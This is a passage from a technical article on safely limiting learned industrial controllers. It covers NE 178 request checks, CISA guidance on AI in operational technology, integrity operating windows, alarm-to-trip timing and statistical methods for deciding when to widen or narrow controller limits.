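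The sender receives feedback about each request. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* states that this feedback does not reveal internal details of the plant. This protects the plant's know-how, but the feedback may omit the value a learned controller needs most, which is the setpoint in force. A controller told only that the plant has refused its request can still read that setpoint through the read-only connection, if the plant makes it available there.

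NE 178 doesn't specify how to carry out each step, so two systems that follow it may protect a plant very differently. Zhao and colleagues run all the steps on one computer near the plant and keep the limits in editable rule files, so anyone who can edit those files can change what the learned controller may do. They also trust an optimiser installed on that computer and exempt it from authentication, though its requests still go through the later steps. The published demonstrations, on a laboratory plant and a single tank, are too limited to show how often such a system would wrongly refuse or accept requests in routine production.

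### Guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) goes further towards human control. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies from seven countries. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

Several of its recommendations bear directly on limits. Operators of critical infrastructure should

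- set safe operating bounds for their devices,
- decide in advance when to fall back from AI to other controls,
- make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control, and
- log the AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines.

CISA also advises against much active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. By contrast, Pakala and Diedrich say that NE 178 calls for automating the acceptance step instead of involving people. Either approach can suit a slow process, and ENEOS's operators entered an RL controller's suggestions by hand for six months. But a controller that acts every minute makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and an operator who had to approve each one would soon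 stop examining them. For such a controller, it is more realistic to have people approve changes to the limits and software check the individual moves.

The two also differ on data connections. CISA prefers sending data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access to it. That suits uses such as predicting when a pump will need maintenance, and most of CISA's examples are of this kind. A learned controller has to send setpoints back, so its return path needs the kind of checks NE 178 describes.

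The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for ranges or rates. CISA says that international technical standards for AI mostly address office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. Engineers therefore rely on older documents for limits on process conditions, and those documents were not written for learned controllers.

### Integrity operating windows

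Clamps limit the manipulated variables, but damage to equipment depends on the conditions inside it. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 180 °C, with an alarm at 186 °C and a trip (an automatic safety shutdown) at 189 °C. Each 1% increase in steam raises the temperature by 1.5 °C, and each 1% cut in feed raises it by 1 °C. If the clamps allow steam to rise by 5% and feed to fall by 4%, neither move alone would reach the trip, but both together would raise the temperature to 191.5 °C.

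The controller can raise the reactor temperature by 7.5 °C using its whole steam range and by 4 °C using its whole feed range. Neither increase alone would trip the reactor, but together they would take it to 191.5 °C with both MVs inside their clamps.

An integrity operating window is a set of limits on the conditions that damage equipment, such as temperature, pressure or acidity. The governing document for refineries and petrochemical plants is the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 584. Its current edition (API, 2021) describes the purpose as minimising unexpected deterioration that could let the contents escape. The limits apply to deviations that last for a predetermined time.

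Davis describes three classes of limit in *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program*. The timescales in the table come from Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020), and the examples come from AIChE (2020).

| Class | Time to significant damage | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | Acidic liquid at the top of a crude oil column | Alarm and immediate action |
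| Standard | Weeks to months | More sulphur in the feed, which speeds up corrosion above 260 °C | Alert and a planned correction |
| Informational | Long term | Nitrogen in the feed, which can contribute to salts that pit the metal | Engineers follow the trend |

Standard limits are the easiest for a learned controller to break unnoticed. If the reactor's standard limit is 184 °C, the controller can run it at 185 °C for a month by using 3.3% more steam, without exceeding a clamp or setting off an alarm. According to Davis, the only notification of such a deviation may be an email to operations and technical staff.

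Training won't teach the policy to limit its time above 184 °C unless its developers design it to. A reward for hourly production rises with temperature, but inspectors find the corrosion only when they open the reactor, perhaps years later. Historical plant data also don't show the corrosion as it happens. Developers can add the window to the controller's CV limits, or give the policy the number of hours already spent above 184 °C and penalise each further hour.

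Feedback can hold a temperature within a window, but some conditions are measured from laboratory samples. AIChE gives weekly sampling as a normal frequency for some variables. A controller that acts every minute acts 10,080 times between weekly samples. It can't hold such a variable within a window by feedback alone, so engineers have to choose limits on the manipulated variables that keep it safe under the worst feed they expect.

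Inspectors also plan their work assuming that a unit will stay within certain conditions. Wider limits for a new controller can invalidate that plan even if production and product quality improve, so the people who own the operating windows should review the change too. AIChE recommends a named steward for each unit and a detailed review after every major maintenance shutdown.

### Alarms and safety trips

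The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, cover alarm management. Both treat an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from an operator. A message that requires no response should therefore not be an alarm, and an alarm provides little protection if the operator has no time to respond.

IEC 61511 covers the safety instrumented systems that trip a plant, from hazard assessment to design, testing and modification. A trip shuts the plant down rather than holding a variable at its limit as a clamp does. In the chemical plant that Siemens simulates, a trip closes all the feed inlets and opens a purge valve.

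The reaction in that plant can run away, meaning that past a certain point the rise in temperature and pressure can become irreversible. Siemens therefore recommends monitoring both the pressure and how fast it rises, because a steep rise is an early sign of a runaway. A trip on temperature alone could come too late.

### How much time the operator has

A move limit gives the operator time only if the alarm comes early enough. Let G be the temperature rise per 1% of steam, R the move limit and D the distance between the alarm and the trip. If a faulty controller keeps adding steam as fast as it can, the time between alarm and trip is

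T = D / (G·R)

With G = 1.5 °C per 1%, R = 0.5% per minute and no lag, the temperature rises by 0.75 °C per minute. The alarm is 6 °C away and sounds after 8 minutes. The trip is another 3 °C away and follows 4 minutes later. Both times hold only if the range clamp doesn't stop the output before the trip.

| Situation | Alarm after (minutes) | Trip after (minutes) | Time between them (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
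| Steam rises by 0.5% per minute | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Steam also rises, and feed falls, by 0.5% per minute | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Steam rises by 0.5% per minute, alarm at 184 °C | 5.3 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Steam rises by 0.2% per minute | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Steam rises by 0.5% per minute, clamp at 55% | 8 | Never | No trip |

Suppose the operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to find the cause and one to switch off the controller and cut the steam. That is five minutes, one more than the original limits allow. A common rule of thumb in risk assessment is to count an operator's response as protection only if at least ten minutes are available. By that standard, the move limit would have to be 0.2% per minute or less.

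Tightening the move limit also slows the controller's useful corrections, so it is not always the best answer. A lower alarm threshold gives the operator more time but causes more nuisance alarms. The range clamp at 55% prevents the trip when only the steam is at fault, because the temperature settles at 187.5 °C. A feed disturbance that added another 2 °C would still cause a trip, so the operator needs the alarm even with the clamp.

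An alarm on the steam can sound sooner than one on the temperature. If it sounds when the steam has risen by 2%, the operator learns of the problem after four minutes, eight minutes before the trip. It would also sound during legitimate corrections of that size, so it suits the first weeks of a new controller better than routine operation.

### What lags do to the budget

Lags delay the alarm without providing extra time to respond. Suppose the temperature follows the steam with a time constant of five minutes. The alarm then sounds after 12.6 minutes instead of 8, and the trip follows 4.2 minutes later if the steam keeps rising.

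By the time of the alarm, however, the steam has risen by 6.3%, which is enough to take the temperature to 189.5 °C. If the operator freezes the steam at that moment, the trip still occurs about ten minutes later, so the steam has to be cut quickly. If the DCS applies the move limit to the operator's corrections as well as the controller's, removing the extra 6.3% takes almost 13 minutes. The operator therefore needs to be able to bypass the controller's move limit.

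A pure delay shortens the time an operator has to respond. If the temperature doesn't respond for two minutes after a change in steam, the operator has only two of the original four minutes to make a correction that can prevent the trip. Slow instruments have a similar effect. The analysers in the Siemens example report compositions only every 6 or 15 minutes, with a further delay, so an alarm on composition could sound long after the problem began.

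The controller may be unable to correct a bad move in that time, even if the fault that caused it was temporary. The MPC in the same example recalculates its moves every 1,640 seconds, or about 27 minutes, so the alarm and the trip could both occur between a bad move and the next calculation. The basic loops run much faster, but they would follow the bad setpoint.

### Why a trip is not an operating limit

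A learned controller needs clamps tight enough to keep trips rare, even if the safety system would catch any serious mistake. A trip stops production, and the restart takes the plant through unusual conditions in which both people and controllers make more mistakes. Frequent trips also make a failure of the safety system more likely to matter.

Suppose a trip has a 2% chance each year of developing a hidden fault that disables it, and technicians find and repair such faults in an annual test. On average, the trip is out of order 1% of the time. If the reactor needs the trip once in ten years, the trip will fail when needed about once in 1,000 years. If the controller instead drives the reactor to the trip point every month, a hidden fault will almost always be followed by a real emergency before the next test. The same trip, with the same annual test, will then fail when needed about once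 in 50 years, which is twenty times as often.

A controller can also misuse the trip by running close to it without setting it off. A policy trained in a simulator with a heavy penalty for trips, but none for alarms, may learn to run at 188 °C if that is the most profitable temperature it can hold. The alarm at 186 °C then stays on, so it can't alert the operator to a new problem. If the steam starts to rise at 0.5% per minute, the reactor trips after 80 seconds. The controller's temperature limit must therefore be far enough below the alarm to leave room for ordinary disturbances.

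## What time at the limits shows about a policy

Engineers deciding whether to widen a controller's limits rely mainly on the record of how it ran inside them. If it ran for a few weeks without an alarm or a trip, the limits may be part of the reason, so the engineers have to work out how much of the record reflects the policy itself.

### What to measure

Time at limit is the share of control intervals in which a given limit binds. If the reactor's move limit binds in 1,200 of 10,000 one-minute intervals, its time at limit is 12%. Each limit needs its own figure. The controller of a crude oil column modeled in Oil & Gas Journal has 40 MVs, so two range limits and two move limits on each would require 160 figures. An average over the 40 MVs would hide problems, because two MVs stuck at a limit all week would raise it by only 5 percentage points.

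Engineers can also use the same log to measure the gap between raw and applied output, the length of each run of saturated intervals, and the direction in which the limit binds. Suppose the move limit binds for 60 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A single hour-long upward run after a feed change suggests that the policy needed to make a large correction and the limit delayed it. Sixty separate one-minute runs, alternating up and down, suggest that the policy is overreacting. If the gap keeps growing while the process measurements stay the same, the controller is probably winding up.

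A controller that accounts for its limits, such as an MPC, doesn't request outputs beyond them, so engineers have to count the intervals in which its output sits at a bound. They also need to log the limits in force, since operators may change them during a shift.

### Two policies with the same record

Suppose a learned controller sets a reactor's steam flow under a move limit of 0.5 percentage points per minute. The feed is steadily getting worse, so the steam the reactor needs rises by 0.5 points a minute, and the flow is already 1.2 points too low. Policy A requests half the shortfall, or +0.6 points, while policy B requests five times the shortfall, or +6 points. The limiter cuts both requests to +0.5, which just matches the rising need. The shortfall stays at 1.2 points, and a minute later each policy repeats its request. As long as the feed keeps getting worse at this rate, the plant's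 records are the same under either policy.

The table shows the moves that reach the plant if an engineer raises the limit to 2 points per minute. It assumes that each change in steam takes full effect within the minute.

| Minute | Either policy, limit 0.5 | Policy A, limit 2 | Policy B, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.60 | +2.0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.55 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.53 | +2.0 |
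| 4 | +0.5 | +0.51 | +1.0 |

Policy A now follows the feed a little more closely, while policy B overshoots and starts to swing.

An engineer can tell the policies apart from a log of the raw outputs, which contains 0.6 for one and 6 for the other. But the log doesn't show what the plant would have done under the wider limit. Clipping policy B's logged requests at 2 instead of 0.5 gives +2 every minute, or 8 points in four minutes. In the table, policy B raises the steam by only 3.5 points, because its first large move changes the shortfall and therefore its next request. Reclipping the log predicts the first move correctly, but from the second minute on, the plant would be in states that the log doesn't contain.

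If a policy has no memory, engineers can also feed the network any measurements they like, including ones the plant has never produced. This shows what the policy would request in those conditions, but not whether the plant would ever reach them. Engineers can't use the clamped record to build a better plant model to predict whether it would, because the steam and the feed always changed together during the clamped minutes and nobody can separate their effects.

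### Why the same reading can be good or bad

A high time at limit can be a sign of good control, because an optimiser should hold an MV at its range limit when the most profitable operating point is there. The article in Oil & Gas Journal counts an MV at its limit as not effectively used, but also attributes MPC's benefits to running the unit against the right constraints. These claims are compatible, so an engineer has to check both whether the controller is holding the unit against the right limits and whether it has enough free MVs to protect the important CVs.

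A low time at limit may only mean that the plant had few disturbances. Suppose policy A's requested moves follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A move limit of 0.5 then binds in 1.2% of intervals. If the feed becomes twice as variable, the requests double in size and the same limit binds in 21% of intervals, even though the policy is unchanged. Similarly, engineers can compare the variability of CVs fairly between two periods only if the disturbances were alike (Oil & Gas Journal). A small share can still be harmful, as Saab's simulated Gripen became very hard to control at about 2%.

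Saturation that alternates between the two limits is usually a worse sign than a long run at one limit. Suppose the feed stops changing while the steam is 0.2 points too low. Policy B outputs +1, which the limit cuts to +0.5, leaving the steam 0.3 points too high. It then outputs −1.5, which the limit cuts to −0.5, and the steam is again 0.2 points too low. Policy B's moves hit a limit in every interval and reverse direction each time, which suggests that its gain is too high. Policy A, starting from the same error, outputs +0.1 and settles.

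Longer alternating runs, such as ten minutes up and ten minutes down, are harder to interpret. They can come from excessive gain, from the lag that a tight move limit adds, or from a disturbance with the same period. A wider limit would reduce the lag but make policy B's swings larger. Engineers therefore need to find the cause before changing the limit, for instance by checking whether a measured upstream disturbance has the same period.

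### How much a clean record proves

If a policy fails in a share p of intervals, and the intervals are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n intervals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 intervals, just under a week at one per minute, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows three failures in the following week. This bound applies to the policy and its limits together. If a limit was binding in 9,000 of those intervals, the policy ran unclamped in only 1,000, and the bound for its unclamped behaviour is ten times as high.

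| Clean record | Independent observations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent intervals | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Only the 1,000 unclamped ones | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 minutes, conditions change hourly | 167 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 unclamped minutes, conditions change hourly | 17 | 16% |

The last two rows allow for correlation. Feed quality and weather change slowly, so the policy may face only one situation in 60 successive minutes instead of 60. In that case the week contains only about 167 different situations, and the bound on the share of intervals with a failure rises accordingly.

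Even 16% may be too optimistic, because the unclamped intervals are not a random sample. The limits didn't bind in those intervals because the policy was requesting small moves, mostly in calm conditions. When it requested large moves, the limiter stopped them. The record therefore contains no large moves, and without a reliable plant model it is compatible with any failure rate for them, up to 100%.

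The same reasoning applies to how long to wait after widening a limit, which depends on the number of intervals in which the applied output went beyond the old limit. In the quiet month above, policy A exceeds the old move limit in 1.2% of intervals, so a clean week under a wider limit adds only about 120 relevant observations. The bound for the new moves is 2.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 such intervals, or about 174 days, and longer if they are correlated. Engineers can shorten the wait by deliberately changing targets to require larger moves, as they do in commissioning.

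### Calculating which limit is worth relaxing

If a controller spends much of its time at a limit, the limit is restricting it, but this doesn't show that relaxing the limit would be worthwhile. *Bayesian Approach for Constraint Analysis of MPC and Industrial Application* (Agarwal, Huang and Tamayo, 2007) estimates the benefit of relaxing an MPC's limits from its operating data and the model's steady-state gains. In each of the paper's two examples, engineers may either keep the limits of each of seven variables or relax them by 10%, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

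For each combination, they compute the most profitable average operating point. They then assume that the variables will scatter around this point as much as they do now, following a bell curve. This gives the probability that a quality variable lies below its range, in each quarter of the range, or above it. Each of these six zones has its own return, so

expected return = Σ (probability of the zone) × (return in the zone)

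The scatter matters because if the average sat on the limit, the product would be out of specification half the time. Finally, a Bayesian network links the choices of limits to their probable results. The engineers can enter a change of limits and read off the expected return, or enter a target return and get the changes most likely to achieve it.

On an industrial distillation column with five MVs, relaxing the limit on the reflux raised the expected return from 123.20 to 123.80 units, or 0.5%. When Agarwal and colleagues entered a target of 123.90, the network proposed changing the limits on three MVs. On a simulated column, relaxing a single MV's limit raised the return from 145.36 to 173.27 units, or 19%. (The text calls this MV the reflux, but the list of variables gives it as the column pressure, so an engineer could not safely act on the result without checking.)

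Wider limits probably account for much less than 19%. Agarwal (2007), in *Probabilistic Approach for MPC Performance Assessment*, applies a different optimiser to the same simulated column and separates two sources of improvement:

| Situation | Expected return (units) |
|---|---|
| Present operation | 145.36 |
| Best operating point within the present limits | 190.64 |
| Best operating point with relaxed limits | 192.38 |

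About 96% of the gain can be achieved without wider limits. An engineer should therefore check whether a controller is making good use of its present range before widening the limits.

Agarwal also tested an earlier method by Xu and colleagues, which sometimes proposed relaxing a limit by 100% or more, or relaxing the limits on product quality. His own optimiser caps the change to each limit, and he set the cap at 10% for most of the adjustable limits on the simulated column.

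Reducing variation is an alternative to widening the limits. His constraints keep each average at least two standard deviations inside its limits. If the reactor temperature has an upper limit of 182 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, its average can be at most 181 °C. Halving the standard deviation raises the permitted average to 181.5 °C, as would raising the limit by half a degree.

All these returns are calculated, not measured on a plant after a change. They assume that the gains still hold at the new operating point and that the scatter stays the same. Oil & Gas Journal warns that when a process reaches a constraint for the first time, poor parts of the model that never mattered before become important. The assumption about scatter is especially doubtful for a learned policy. With a steady feed, policy B's swings are as wide as its move limit, so raising the limit from 0.5 to 2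 quadruples them. The calculation can help engineers choose which limit to study next, but it doesn't show that relaxing that limit is safe.

### Growing a safe range from one safe action

Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, work on the safety question. They assume that engineers start with very little knowledge of the plant except for one action that is safe when held constantly. In a data centre, this could be running the fans and the cooling water at high flow, which is expensive but keeps the air cool. The method gradually expands a ball around this action, meaning all combinations of settings within a distance δ of it:

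1. The controller tries random actions inside the ball.
2. It fits a linear model to the results and calculates an error bound ε, so that the true model lies within ε of the fitted one with, for example, 95% confidence. Four times as much data halves ε.
3. A search looks for the worst case, a model within ε and a sequence of actions inside a larger trial ball that together push a temperature over its limit.
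4. If the search finds no such case, it doubles the radius and tries again. Once it finds one, it narrows the radius down to the largest that passes.
5. The controller explores the new ball, and the cycle repeats.

The search has to cover whole sequences because an action can be safe for one step but make a later violation unavoidable. In an example by Lu and colleagues, a variable with a limit of 1 starts at 0.5. The first action lowers it to 0.25 but also raises a second variable to 1. At the next step the first variable reaches 1.125, whatever the controller does. A steam-heated process with a delay can behave like this, because heat already on its way to the sensor will arrive even if the controller cuts the steam.

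This approach avoids the problem of policies A and B because, if every sequence of actions inside the ball is safe, any policy that stays inside it is also safe, even if nobody has examined its raw outputs.

The method's drawback is that it needs very accurate models. Lu and colleagues tested it on a simulated cooling unit with two MVs. When the possible model error exceeded 2.15%, the ball shrank to the single safe action. After 20,000 steps of 30 seconds, or almost seven days, exploration in one ball had reduced the calculated error bound to about 1.5%, while the true error was about 0.4%. Exploring in up to 14 overlapping balls reduced these figures to 1.1% and 0.2%. The calculated bound was therefore four to five times the true error. Exploring on many units at once, as on Google's server floor, would save time, but a plant with a single reactor can't do that.

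The guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. The experiments tested only whether the expected temperature stayed below its limit, so noise could still push the actual temperature over it. The search for the worst case can get stuck at a local optimum and miss a dangerous sequence. Even with a strict guarantee for each sequence, the risk accumulates over many sequences. If each ten-minute sequence had a 0.1% chance of a violation, a day of them would have a 13% chance. The argument also assumes a linear plant that settles by itself, so it doesn't apply to a reactor that can run away.

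### Widening one step at a time

Widening one limit at a time makes it easier to trace a problem to its cause. If engineers widen the steam's range and raise its move limit on the same day and the temperature starts to swing, they won't know which change to reverse. MVs that have to move together, such as reflux and boilup in a high-purity column, are an exception because widening the limits on only one could distort their combined move.

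Raising the move limit in small steps also reduces the harm from a policy like B. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 widens the swings by 20%, which is noticeable but much less harmful than the fourfold increase at a limit of 2. If a CV's swings grow in proportion to the limit, the limit is containing an unstable loop, and the policy needs retuning or retraining before anyone widens the limit further.

Before each step, engineers can replay past disturbances in a simulator with the wider limit. The policy has to run in a closed loop with the simulated plant, so that each move affects the next measurement. The first replay should use the old limits. If the simulator doesn't roughly reproduce the recorded time at limit and swings, its forecast for the wider limit deserves little trust. In the Darmstadt trial, the simulated running times of the heat-and-power units were less than half the real ones.

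Several plant models may fit the clamped data equally well, so a good match under the old limits is still not enough. Engineers can borrow an idea from Lu and colleagues and replay the disturbances with all of these models, focusing mainly on the worst result. With policy A, each interval multiplies the shortfall by 1 − 0.5g, where g is the ratio of the steam's true effect to its assumed effect. The loop is stable as long as g is below 4, so almost any plausible model gives a good result. With policy B, the factor is 1 − 5g, and the loop is stable only if g is below 0.4.

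Changing one number can also invalidate an earlier safety calculation, as happened with the 737 MAX. In the alarm example above, raising the steam's move limit from 0.5 to 2 points per minute cuts the operator's time between alarm and trip from four minutes to one. The engineers would have to lower the alarm threshold or tighten the range clamp before raising the move limit.

### When to narrow the limits again

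Before engineers widen a limit, they should decide what would make them narrow it again, because they may be tempted to explain away a warning after a profitable week. They can prepare one test from the log. Suppose policy A's requests have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so that a move limit of 0.5 binds in 21% of intervals. If nothing else changes, a limit of 1 should bind in 1.2%. If it binds in 15%, either the disturbances have grown or the larger moves have taken the plant into states where the policy behaves differently. Until the engineers know which, they have good reason to return to the old limit.

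Other signs that justify narrowing are

- a CV that crosses its alarm threshold after a move larger than the old limit allowed,
- moves that reverse direction much more often than before,
- prediction errors that grow when the plant enters the new range, and
- a failed sensor or an MV out of service, if nobody tested the wider limits in that condition.

A single failure doesn't establish that a policy fails too often. If the acceptable failure rate is 0.1%, a policy that just meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in its first 100 independent intervals beyond the old limit. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5%. Since returning to the old limit for a few days usually has little downside, engineers can do so after the first failure while they investigate, and treat a second as strong evidence against the policy.

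Narrowing a clamp while the controller is running can make the setpoint jump. The engineer can avoid this by moving the clamp at the rate set by the move limit. The old range may also be too narrow if conditions have changed since the engineer widened the clamp. For example, a tank whose inflow has risen could overflow under its old outflow clamp, so the operators would have to cut the inflow first or control the outflow themselves.
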